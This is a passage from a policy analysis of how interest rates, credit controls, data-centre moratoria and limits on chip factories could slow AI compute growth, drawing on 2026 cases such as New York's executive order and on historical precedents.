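Aldasoro and colleagues mostly support Goolsbee about the short run. In standard economic models, AI tends to be inflationary because households spend more when they expect higher incomes. The effect is weaker, and may reverse, if productivity grows faster than people expected or if workers save more because they fear losing their jobs.

Warsh and Goolsbee could both be right, but about different years. Investment is adding to demand now, and any large gain in supply will come later. Goolsbee's timing matters more for rate decisions in 2026, and Warsh voted with everyone else to raise rates when inflation stayed high. A chairman would find it difficult to keep rates low with inflation at 3.6%, whatever he believes about AI in the long run.

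Both sides cite Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve during the internet boom of the 1990s. Karl Smith argues against early tightening in *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Greenspan suspected that official statistics were missing the productivity gains from computers, so he did not try to stop the expansion when unemployment fell below the level economists thought safe. Productivity growth then rose from about 1.5% a year in the early 1990s to as much as 4.2% in 1999, and unemployment fell to 3.9%. Smith thinks today's statistics miss the gains from AI in the same way, and that higher rates could slow AI investment and cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

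Starting in 1994, the Federal Reserve under Greenspan doubled its policy rate in a year, from 3% to 6%, and bond investors suffered heavy losses. This was faster than Smith suggests in describing Greenspan as raising rates "slowly and steadily". The boom followed anyway, which weakens the claim that higher rates would stifle a technology. Greenspan's patience is better known from 1996, when he resisted colleagues who were pressing for another increase.

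In *Central Bankers Beware* (2026), Bernard Connolly, an economist and longtime critic of central banks, interprets the same decade in the opposite way, arguing that Greenspan raised rates too late and too little. At first, expectations of future supply created more than enough demand. Then, in the summer of 2000, companies realised they would not find customers for all their new capacity, and investment collapsed just as the supply arrived. The Federal Reserve cut rates to limit the damage, which Connolly believes fed the housing bubble that ended in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

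Connolly uses the example of Robinson Crusoe to explain why rates should rise. If Crusoe decides to build a ladder, he has to spend less time gathering food or working on other projects. In a modern economy no single person makes that choice, so higher interest rates are needed to get people to save more and put off their less valuable projects. On this theory, tightening during an AI boom is meant to free workers and materials for AI at the expense of kitchens, shops and ordinary factories. A rate rise that worked as Connolly intends would therefore do little to slow AI, because most AI investment would stay in place.

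Connolly also says that consumers were extremely confident in the 1990s, whereas many now fear that AI will take their jobs. If that fear leads them to spend less, they may free enough resources for AI that interest rates need not rise much.

If ordinary borrowers had to cut their spending enough to offset all the demand from AI, they could suffer badly. Paul Donovan of UBS argues that this would take a near-recession among them, and points out that wages are already falling behind prices. By the autumn, mortgage rates had topped 7% and home sales had fallen sharply. If AI investment added 1% of GDP to American demand in a year and housing construction, which is around 4% of GDP, had to offset all of it, construction would have to shrink by a quarter. The true figure would be lower, because many AI chips come from abroad and other industries would also contract. Even so, the Federal Reserve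 has a duty to maintain employment, so officials would probably accept some extra inflation before tightening that much.

That duty could also push rates the other way. If AI began to replace workers in large numbers, unemployment would rise, wages would stagnate and inflation would probably fall. The Federal Reserve would then have good reason to cut rates, even if AI was advancing faster than ever. Lower rates would do little for people whose skills employers no longer needed, but they would make data centres slightly cheaper to build.

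### The neutral rate under very fast growth

Whether an interest rate is high or low depends on the neutral rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The neutral rate rises with growth, because people who expect to be much richer next year see little reason to save this year. A simple model used throughout economics puts it this way:

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience is measured by ρ (rho), which is how much people prefer to consume now rather than a year from now. The value people get from an extra dollar falls as they get richer, and θ (theta) measures how quickly. If θ is 1, a person who consumes 20% more gets about a sixth less benefit from each extra dollar.

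Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect to consume 20% more next year. A dollar next year is then worth a sixth less to them because they will be richer, and another 1% less because they are impatient. A borrower must therefore offer them about 21% interest to make saving worthwhile.

| Growth in consumption | Neutral real rate if θ = 1 | Neutral real rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
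| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 20% | 21% | 41% |

*(ρ = 1% throughout.)*

The formula predicts the direction of changes in the neutral rate better than its level. With growth of 2%, it gives a neutral rate of at least 3% after inflation. In 2025 the median Federal Reserve official put the long-run policy rate at 3%, or 1% after subtracting inflation of 2%. One reason for the gap is that the formula leaves out people's willingness to accept lower returns on safe assets.

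Even modest effects of AI can be large compared with actual rate changes. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the median estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth is about 0.5 percentage points a year. If consumption grew that much faster and θ were 1, the neutral rate would rise by half a point, twice the rate increase of September 2026. A central bank could then raise its rate by less than that and still restrain the economy less than before.

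The September rate was low in real terms anyway. The policy rate was near 3.9% and inflation was 3.6%, so the real rate was about 0.3%, below the 1% that the median official had considered neutral a year earlier. If borrowers expected inflation to fall, their real rate was higher, which partly explains why officials disagree. In June, several thought policy was not restrictive, while a few called it slightly restrictive.

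In a fast takeoff, the neutral rate could rise far above the actual real interest rate. If consumption grew 20% a year, the neutral rate would be at least 21%, so a real rate of 10% would encourage borrowing even though it would be very high by the standards of the 2010s. Even in 1981, when the Federal Reserve was fighting severe inflation, the policy rate peaked at around 19% with inflation near 10%, so the real rate was only about 9%.

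A central bank cannot observe the neutral rate, so its officials would learn of an increase mainly from rising inflation. They would then be reluctant to raise rates to levels that no living banker had seen. Policy would probably be too loose for some time. A rate change has its greatest effect on investment only after about a year and a half, so a takeoff lasting months could be over before then.

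The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, average income could grow by 20% while many people's incomes stood still. A mortgage at 21% above inflation would be unaffordable for anyone whose pay didn't grow about as fast as the average. AI could also become far more capable than people well before it raised consumption by close to 20% a year, because building factories and developing medicines takes time. The neutral rate would then rise less, and ordinary interest rates would remain more effective at slowing the economy.

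### What long-term interest rates say about AI

If investors expected a takeoff, long-term real interest rates would rise before it arrived. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to infer what investors expected from AI. Investors who thought AI would soon make everyone much richer would save less and borrow more, which would raise rates. Those who thought it would soon kill everyone would also save less, since they would not live to spend the money. A 1% yearly chance of extinction should add about one percentage point to the real rate. The paper found that long-term real rates were low by this standard in early 2023, and concluded that investors did not expect either kind of AI within about 30 years. It also found that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

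One objection is that bond investors may be wrong. Few of them study AI, and a trader who believes in a takeoff has to hold a bet against long-term bonds for years before it pays. Someone who expects extinction could benefit only by borrowing and spending beforehand. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone with better information than the market should be able to make money from it, so believing that the market is badly mistaken requires strong evidence.

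A more serious difficulty is that AI could also make people save more, which pushes interest rates down. A worker who expects to lose a job to AI has reason to save. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple formula, investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. But the sample is small, and fear of losing work would also lower yields, so low rates are weaker evidence against a takeoff than they first appear.

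Real yields have since been rising. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, higher real rates pushed American government bond yields up by 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points between the June and July meetings of 2026. But investors were expecting the Federal Reserve to tighten, so the rise does not necessarily mean that they had come to expect explosive growth.

### Higher rates without a central bank's decision

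Long-term real rates depend less on central banks than on how much people worldwide want to save and invest. AI borrowing, which may already be pushing up American bond yields, could therefore raise rates worldwide. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, and AI investment is just under 1% of output, or about 4% of all investment. If AI investment grew as the industry expects, its share would be nearly a tenth by 2030. That would require more saving or less investment in other projects.

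Research on government borrowing gives a rough idea of how much an AI boom would raise interest rates. In *New Evidence on the Interest Rate Effects of Budget Deficits and Debt*, Thomas Laubach (2009) estimated that long-term American rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the expected budget deficit grows by 1% of GDP. If AI investment worldwide rose from 1% to 2.5% of output and had a similar effect, long-term rates would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. This extrapolates from one country's government to the whole world's companies, and AI firms still pay for much of their investment from profits, but it suggests that the boom would put a small amount of upward pressure on rates.

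A country at the centre of the boom can also borrow from the others. Connolly notes that a country facing a world interest rate can use foreign capital to import resources instead of giving up its own projects. The United States was doing this in 2026, when foreign money flowed heavily into American shares. Some of that money may have come from AI, since chip exporters such as South Korea and Taiwan have earned far more from the boom and can lend some of the proceeds back.

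Higher interest rates caused by the AI boom can slow it, but they can hardly end it unless lenders lose confidence. If builders cut back, rates would fall and some builders would return.

### Controls on credit to one sector

A government that wanted to restrain AI without hurting home buyers could try to limit lending to AI companies directly. The United States last used broad controls on credit in 1980, when inflation was above 14%. The Credit Control Act of 1969 allowed the president to authorise the Federal Reserve to regulate any kind of lending to fight inflation, and President Carter gave that authorisation on 14 March. *Credit Controls: 1980* (Schreft, 1990) describes what followed.

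The Federal Reserve's measures looked mild. It asked banks to keep loan growth between 6% and 9% for the year. Lenders that increased their credit-card and unsecured personal lending had to deposit 15% of the increase with the Federal Reserve, where it earned no interest. Loans for cars and houses were exempt if the purchase itself secured the loan.

The public response was much stronger than the rules required. Some people cut up their credit cards and posted the pieces to the White House. Car sales fell despite the exemption. The economy shrank at an annual rate of about 8% in the second quarter of 1980. The Federal Reserve began loosening the controls in May and abandoned them in July. Spending and borrowing then recovered quickly, and inflation remained so high that the Federal Reserve had to tighten again by raising interest rates. The controls were only one cause of the slump. A recession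 had already begun in January, and banks were charging their best customers up to 20% interest by April.

Households misunderstood the credit controls of 1980, but AI companies have lawyers and would understand new controls and look for ways around them. If a rule limited bank loans, a developer could turn to a private-credit fund, a foreign lender or a lease from a richer company. If the rule covered every loan in the country, hyperscalers could still spend their profits. The largest effect could be on lenders, because a sudden official signal might frighten them into restricting credit more than the rule required, as it frightened consumers in 1980.

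No American official now has the power that Carter used, because the Credit Control Act expired in 1982. Congress would have to pass a new law before the president or the Federal Reserve could order lenders in general to restrict credit to AI companies. The remaining powers lie with several agencies and exist mostly to keep financial institutions safe:

| Part of the financial system | Who can act now | What they can do |
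|---|---|---|
| Banks | Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Require more capital, enforce limits on lending to one borrower, and press banks to reduce concentrated risks |
| Purchases of shares with borrowed money | Federal Reserve | Raise the share of the price that buyers must pay themselves |
| Private-credit funds | Securities and Exchange Commission | Enforce disclosure rules and, for some types of fund, legal limits on borrowing |
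| Very large non-bank lenders | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Place a company under Federal Reserve supervision |
| Insurers that invest in private credit | State regulators | Require more capital against risky investments |

National banks generally cannot lend more than 15% of their capital to one borrower, or 25% with certain easily sold securities as collateral. This limits each bank's exposure to a company such as Oracle, but several banks can share a larger loan. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators, needs a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary to put a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision. The president appoints the Treasury secretary, so an administration that favours the AI buildout can block that supervision.

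Bank regulators would have to justify any limit by the danger to banks, and they could do so. In October almost all Federal Reserve officials discussed what might happen if returns on AI investment disappointed investors, and most noted that AI debt was growing fast, much of it through complex and opaque arrangements. Free Press Journal's *US Fed Rate Hike* (2026) also reported their concern about debt-funded infrastructure. Regulators could make banks hold more capital against loans to data-centre developers and to the private-credit funds that finance them. This would indirectly reach some private lending, because many of the funds borrow from banks. Amazon and Alphabet would be little affected, since they can sell bonds directly to pension funds and insurers. As with higher interest rates, developers and small cloud companies would suffer first.

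## How bans on new data centres work and how much building they stop

A large data centre needs suitably zoned land, a building permit, environmental permits for its backup generators and water use, and a connection to the electricity grid. Different authorities control these, and any one of them can use its existing powers to hold up a project. Most of the American authorities that did so in 2026 were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. As with interest rates, slower AI progress would be a side effect.

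### Legal forms

The most common restriction on new data centres in the United States is a zoning moratorium. A city or county council votes to stop accepting applications for data centres, typically for a few months to two years, while its staff write permanent rules. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states had at least one city or county with such a pause by August 2026. Few of these measures were outright bans. Councils have a legal reason to prefer pauses, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002, in a case about building around Lake Tahoe, that a 32-month moratorium did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A developer that already has its permits and has begun building can usually finish.

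A state can withhold the permits it issues itself, which are mostly environmental. This covers a much larger area than one council's ban, but it doesn't stop projects that need only local approval.

Grid operators and electricity companies can refuse to connect a site. In March 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in and around Columbus because its transmission lines could not carry the extra load, and it resumed in 2025. Such a refusal needs no vote, but a developer with enough money can get around it by generating its own electricity. The AI company xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis while waiting for a full grid connection.

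States can also remove tax breaks, which makes building more expensive without forbidding it. Around three dozen states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Since computing equipment makes up about two thirds of a campus's cost, a 6% sales tax on it would add roughly 4% to the total. Yearly cost would rise by about 5%, slightly less than it would from a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates. If only one state removes its exemption, a developer can avoid the tax by building in a neighbouring state.

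### New York's order

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres. It applies to facilities that can use 50 megawatts or more. According to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must stop processing discretionary permits for them, which are permits it has some freedom to refuse.

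The order has no end date, although press reports described a ban of up to a year. The pause lasts until another state department completes an environmental review of the whole industry, which Hochul expects to take about a year. On 17 September, the state's Public Service Commission published a draft list of subjects for the review, including water supplies, noise and electricity customers' bills, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). The campaign group Climate Families NY complains in *Gov. Hochul* (2026) that the governor is hurrying the review to end the pause.

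Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or certain research are exempt from the pause, including the state's own Empire AI consortium. Applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July can go ahead, as can projects of any size that need only local permits. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that having started construction does not in itself exempt a project, so a half-built centre with an incomplete application for a state permit could be stuck.

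The threshold also allows fairly large sites. Fifty megawatts is a quarter of the power of the 200-megawatt campus described earlier, enough for roughly 290 racks of AI chips at a cost of about $2 billion. A supporter of tighter rules quoted by the newspaper group CNHI pointed out that several proposed facilities in the state would use less than 50 megawatts.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. It would halt new permits for data centres of more than 20 megawatts for a year, according to its sponsor's account in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. It would spare projects already under construction when it took effect. Some of its other provisions would outlast the pause. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, reports that large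 data centres would have to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and that existing ones that use a lot of water for cooling might also face new rules. The bill was on its way to the governor at the start of December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that Hochul would veto it by the end of the year.

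An earlier bill would have gone further, according to DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. It would have stopped all state and local permits for data centres for at least three years, including any that unfinished data centres still needed before opening.

Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the development stopped by New York's order at $10 billion. That would buy about a quarter of a gigawatt of data centres if the sum includes chips, or about three quarters of a gigawatt if it covers only buildings and power equipment. One affected project is in Lansing, where TeraWulf wants to build on the site of an old coal power station, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests for grid connections,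 but many of those projects were a long way from construction. New York had also never attracted the biggest data centres, according to Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (2026).

### Maine, Edmond and Memphis

Maine nearly imposed a moratorium before New York did. In April 2026 its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new facilities above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Maine did abolish its tax incentives for data centres and set up a council to recommend statewide rules, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). New York avoided a similar dispute by allowing projects to proceed if their applications were already well advanced.

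City moratoria are usually simpler and broader within their small territory. Edmond, a suburb of Oklahoma City, does not accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data centre, so its pause covers expansions of existing sites as well as new ones. On 9 November its council voted 5–0 to extend the pause to 30 June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

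Memphis matters more for AI because xAI built its Colossus supercomputer there. An 18-month moratorium failed in the city council on a 6–6 vote, but on 20 October the council passed a 135-day one by 7–5. It does not affect chips already running, and it is barely longer than the 122 days xAI took in 2024 to install the first 100,000 Colossus chips in a disused factory.

| Measure | Size of data centre | Length | What it stops |
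|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | 50 MW or more | Until a review ends, perhaps a year | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| New York's bill | Above 20 MW | One year | New permits |
| Maine's vetoed bill | Above 20 MW | 18 months | New facilities |
| Edmond | Any | To 30 June 2027 | Rezoning and building permits, including for expansions |

A moratorium can outlast its first deadline. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August, and its council was still arguing over the permanent rules in November. More cities may adopt moratoria, since voters backed tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November.

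A long list of moratoria can exaggerate their effect. Boise, Idaho, banned what it calls "mega data centers" in November but had no applications for any. New York was not a major location for data centres either. Places with few data centres lose little by banning them, so bans have tended to be in places where companies were not about to build much. A moratorium would withhold the most compute in Northern Virginia and Texas, but their large data-centre industries pay local taxes and employ builders.

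### How much capacity opposition stopped in 2026

Several organisations count the American projects that local opposition has disrupted. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security firm 10a Labs, found in *Q1 2026* that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter. For the summer, Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) uses a count by the tracker Relae, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the investment lost. The news site Heatmap searched public records and companies' financial information for *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and concluded that opposition had cost developers much more than people had realised.

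| Period | Source | Status | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Johnson, McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| January to early October 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | – | Over $260 billion |

The three quarterly figures add up to about $262 billion, close to Heatmap's total. The match is partly coincidence, because the quarterly figures mix delays with cancellations and may count the same project twice, for example if opponents delayed it in February and its developer abandoned it in August.

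How much electrical capacity these dollar totals represent depends on whether developers' announced prices include chips. At $41 billion for a complete one-gigawatt campus, or about $13 billion without the chips, Heatmap's $260 billion would represent about 6 gigawatts if the prices included chips and about 20 if they didn't.

Older figures suggest the upper end. Opponents stopped at least 25 projects in 2025, which would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, or about 190 megawatts each, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). If the 120 projects that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 were of similar size, they would have used about 23 gigawatts. Their combined price of $198 billion would then be under $9 billion per gigawatt, which is so low that few of the announced prices can have included the chips.

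The cancelled capacity is roughly between a quarter of the capacity under construction in the United States and slightly more than all of it. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, which would pay for about 18 gigawatts a year if all of it went into complete American campuses. Some of the money goes abroad or into other things, but other companies build too, so this figure is only a rough guide. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so if 18 gigawatts open each year, 18 to 27 gigawatts should be under construction at any one time.

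The cancellations look smaller when compared with longer-term plans. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, that developers intend to start between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations up to October equal about 9% of that.

### Announced projects and real ones

Many announced data centres will never be built, with or without a ban. A developer looking for one site may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it first gets a good offer. Each request enters a separate queue, so one project can be counted several times. Some applicants have no tenant and no money, and hope to get a grid connection and sell the site to someone who has both.

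Ohio shows how large this problem can be. When AEP Ohio began accepting data centres again in 2025, new rules required them to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, even if they used less. Under these rules, the requests in its queue fell by more than half, from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

Even projects with opening dates are often doubtful. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 gigawatts of data centres worldwide were due to open that year but showed no sign of construction. Building takes at least a year, so most of them could not have opened on time. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half of the data centres due in 2026 will be late. Trouble getting electricity is a major reason, alongside local resistance, so some of the projects that opponents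 stopped would have been waiting for a transformer anyway.

If half of the 6 to 20 gigawatts would really have been built, and would have opened evenly over five years because large campuses open in phases, the loss is roughly 0.6 to 2 gigawatts a year. That is 3% to 11% of the roughly 18 gigawatts that the country might add in a year. Even at 11%, with none of the lost capacity rebuilt elsewhere, the world's stock of AI compute after a year would be about 5% below trend, which is less than three weeks of growth. The cancellations of 2026 alone therefore did little to slow AI, though the effect could be much larger if opposition kept spreading or a few very big sites were lost.

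### To the next county, another state or abroad

The calculation counts every cancelled project as lost, but developers can often build elsewhere. A ban's effect on compute depends largely on how far away they have to build.

A developer can sometimes get around a local refusal by moving a short distance or not at all. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a proposed data centre that would have used city water. The developer kept the site under county rules and changed the design to air cooling. Memphis borders Mississippi, and xAI already has a site just across the state line in Southaven. Neighbouring governments can also compete for tax revenue that one of them has turned down.

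Moving a project to another state adds cost and delay, because the developer must buy land, apply for permits and wait in a new queue for electricity, which can take longer than construction. Large companies reduce the delay by preparing many sites at once, so if they lose one they can use the next. AI training can take place almost anywhere with power, because the computation doesn't have to be near users. A state ban therefore reduces total compute by much less than the capacity it blocks. If electricity limits building everywhere, though, losing a site with a good grid connection does reduce or delay compute, because the next site has less power or gets it later.

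Three foreign halts have lasted long enough to show where building goes:

| Place | Halt | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer | No new data centres from July 2019 for about a year | Limits on total power and a few permitted zones |
| Singapore | No new data centres from 2019 to January 2022 | A competition for small amounts of efficient capacity |
| Dublin | No new grid connections from about the end of 2021, originally until 2028 | From December 2025, connections for sites with their own generation or storage |

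Singapore's pause had the clearest effect on its neighbours. The city-state is short of land and energy, and data centres were using about 7% of its electricity in 2020. After the pause it awarded only 80 megawatts to four applicants in 2023, and in 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 more. Developers went to Johor, the part of Malaysia across a narrow strait, which had cheap land and power and was close enough to serve Singapore's customers. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and well over a gigawatt by 2024, counting centres still in planning. The pause cannot explain all of this growth, because the AI boom began soon afterwards and would have benefited Johor anyway. Johor's government has since begun rejecting applications too.

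In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a new data centre would strain the local network. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then effectively closed the Dublin area to new applicants. Centres with existing contracts kept opening and filling up, and data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Some developers tried to connect to the gas network and generate their own power. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly put Dublin projects on hold in 2022 and looked at London, Frankfurt and Madrid.

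In the Netherlands, a national halt followed Amsterdam's local one. The largest data centres needed more land than was available in Amsterdam, and Microsoft and Google were building in the north of the country before the city's pause. Meta then proposed a huge campus in Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam. The plan caused a national argument, and in February 2022 the Dutch government banned new data centres of at least 70 megawatts on more than 10 hectares everywhere except two northern areas, initially for nine months. Meta gave up on Zeewolde that year.

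All three places are small, and their restrictions probably pushed far more building elsewhere than they prevented worldwide. A country that holds most of the world's AI compute would be much harder to replace.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's expulsion of bitcoin miners in 2021 is the best example of a large country shutting down its share of a worldwide computing industry. Miners run specialised computers that guess solutions to a puzzle, and earn new coins when they find one. Anyone can use the public record of solved puzzles to estimate how many guesses miners worldwide make each second, so the effect of the ban was visible within days.

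China hosted about 44% of this mining power in May 2021, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. On 21 May the central government called for a crackdown on mining. Over the following weeks, provinces including Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan ordered miners to close, and a nationwide ban came in September.

World mining power fell by about half between mid-May, when the crackdown began, and early July. It returned to its May level by about December. Miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and the American share rose from 17% in April 2021 to 38% in January 2022. Some miners stayed in China and operated in secret. Cambridge's estimate of the Chinese share was zero in July and August but back above 20% in September.

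AI companies could not move as quickly as cryptocurrency miners. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and needs little more than cheap electricity, a fan and an ordinary internet connection. An AI rack can weigh more than a tonne and needs specialised power, specialised cooling and fast links to thousands of other chips. If a country ordered its AI data centres to close, most of the racks would have nowhere to go for a year or more.

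A ban on new buildings is much milder than what China did. It displaces only chips not yet installed, which suppliers can send elsewhere. The delay then depends on how soon developers finish a suitable building abroad, and they may already have one under construction.

### Existing sites and better chips

A ban on new sites normally leaves existing ones running. New York has more than 130 data centres that the order does not close. Their owners can replace old servers with AI chips. Work inside a building often needs no new environmental permit unless the owner adds generators or uses more water.

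Many American data centres still serve other uses, such as websites, business software and cryptocurrency mining, and could in principle be converted to AI. Only part of this space is realistically available, because a conventional hall would need an extensive refit and its current customers would still need somewhere to put their servers. Cryptocurrency mining sites are easier to convert because they have large power connections and relatively few customers to move. Several mining companies, including TeraWulf, have already begun leasing space for AI.

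Better chips would increase compute even if owners converted nothing. Leading AI chips have delivered about 40% more computation per unit of electricity each year, according to Epoch AI. If the power available to AI were fixed, regularly replacing chips would eventually let compute grow by about 40% a year, doubling about every two years, compared with recent growth of 150% a year. Most AI chips are less than two years old, so owners would not gain much from replacing them at first.

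A government could close this gap by limiting the electricity each site may use for AI, or requiring a permit to install AI racks in an existing building. Edmond's refusal to permit expansions closes part of it. But restricting the chips inside requires inspectors to know what a data centre is computing, which zoning officials have never needed to know.

### How soon a ban would reduce compute

The delay depends mostly on the stage at which a ban stops a project.

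| What the ban stops | When compute falls below its previous trend |
|---|---|
| New applications | After two years or more |
| The start of construction | After 12 to 18 months |
| The completion or opening of data centres | Within weeks or months |
| The operation of existing data centres | Almost at once |

The first row assumes that permits and a grid connection take at least a year before building starts. Most American moratoria fall in this row, and many will expire before the projects they delayed could have opened. New York's order can have an effect somewhat sooner because it can apply to projects that are already under construction but still lack a state permit.

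If a ban stopped new construction but let builders finish existing projects, the world's stock of AI chips could grow 2.5-fold to fourfold before the ban had any effect, assuming growth continued at its recent rate. Operating compute would fall only if existing sites were ordered to close or, gradually, as chips wore out.

### What a national ban would add

A national ban would stop companies from relocating to another county or state, which is easier than moving abroad. It would also cover the places where companies most want to build, which are the least likely to ban data centres on their own. Some members of Congress have proposed a federal moratorium.

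Suppose the United States banned all new data centres but let projects already under way finish. In the first year after those projects finished, the world's compute would have grown 2.5-fold without the ban, with 72% of new chips going to the United States, the same as its share of recent sales.

| Share of barred chips that other countries install | Growth in world compute that year | Compute compared with no ban |
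|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 57% |
| Half | 2-fold | 78% |
| All | 2.5-fold | 100% |

*(Ignoring refits of existing sites and chips that wear out.)*

The outcome in the bottom row is unlikely in the first year, because other countries would have to install about 3.6 times as many chips as they otherwise would, and their electricity grids are often full. But developers would have had 12 to 18 months' warning of the ban and could have used that time to build in places such as the Gulf states, which have land, energy and money. Over several years the loss could become much smaller.

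The American government could limit relocation by controlling exports, which no city or state can do. Nvidia is an American company, and the federal government already requires licences to sell its best chips to China and some other countries. If it refused licences for the chips that a domestic ban displaced, companies could not install them in Abu Dhabi or Johor. The controls would not cover chips made entirely without American technology, and chipmakers could store the rest until the ban ended. Combining a ban with export controls would reduce American companies' sales at home and abroad, so it would face much stronger opposition than a zoning pause in a single city.

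## How a moratorium on chip factories would work

Companies can escape a national ban on data centres by installing their chips abroad. A moratorium on chip factories would be harder to escape, because very few countries can make advanced chips.

Chips are also scarcer than buildings at the moment. Power for data centres was the most common limit on the growth of compute in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. While chips are the limit, cancelling a data centre may barely reduce the world's compute, because its chips go to another building that was waiting for them. A cut in chip production, by contrast, reduces compute one for one.

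### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip contains logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic dies are small rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits beside them and feeds them data fast enough to keep them running.

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and sends the design to TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw features smaller than a virus. It cuts the wafers into dies and joins them to memory in a single package using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before.

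One company, or a handful, controls each step, as CNAS and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describe.

| Step | Who controls it | AI's share of output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 66% of AI computing power, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | – |
| EUV machines | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | – |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, with about 90% | About 12% |
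| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, with nearly all of it | Over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | Chiefly TSMC | Over 90% |

*(The last column gives the share that the four largest American designers of AI chips used.)*

Other countries hold less visible positions in the chip supply chain. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some critical machinery, while American and European companies control most chip-design software. A moratorium would therefore have several possible enforcers.

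A new leading-edge fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, largely because of its clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC's factory for the generation of chips due in 2028 will cost more than $32 billion, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. By May 2026, customers had reserved all of TSMC's capacity for its newest process through 2028, as well as all the capacity of a planned Arizona fab on which construction had not begun.

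Recent experience suggests that a ban on new fabs would work slowly. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, because memory was losing money and all of them remembered building too much after the pandemic. CNAS blames this caution for much of the shortage in 2026. Yet the computing power of new AI chips kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, because AI companies outbid phone makers for capacity at existing factories.

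### Gwern's argument and today's industry

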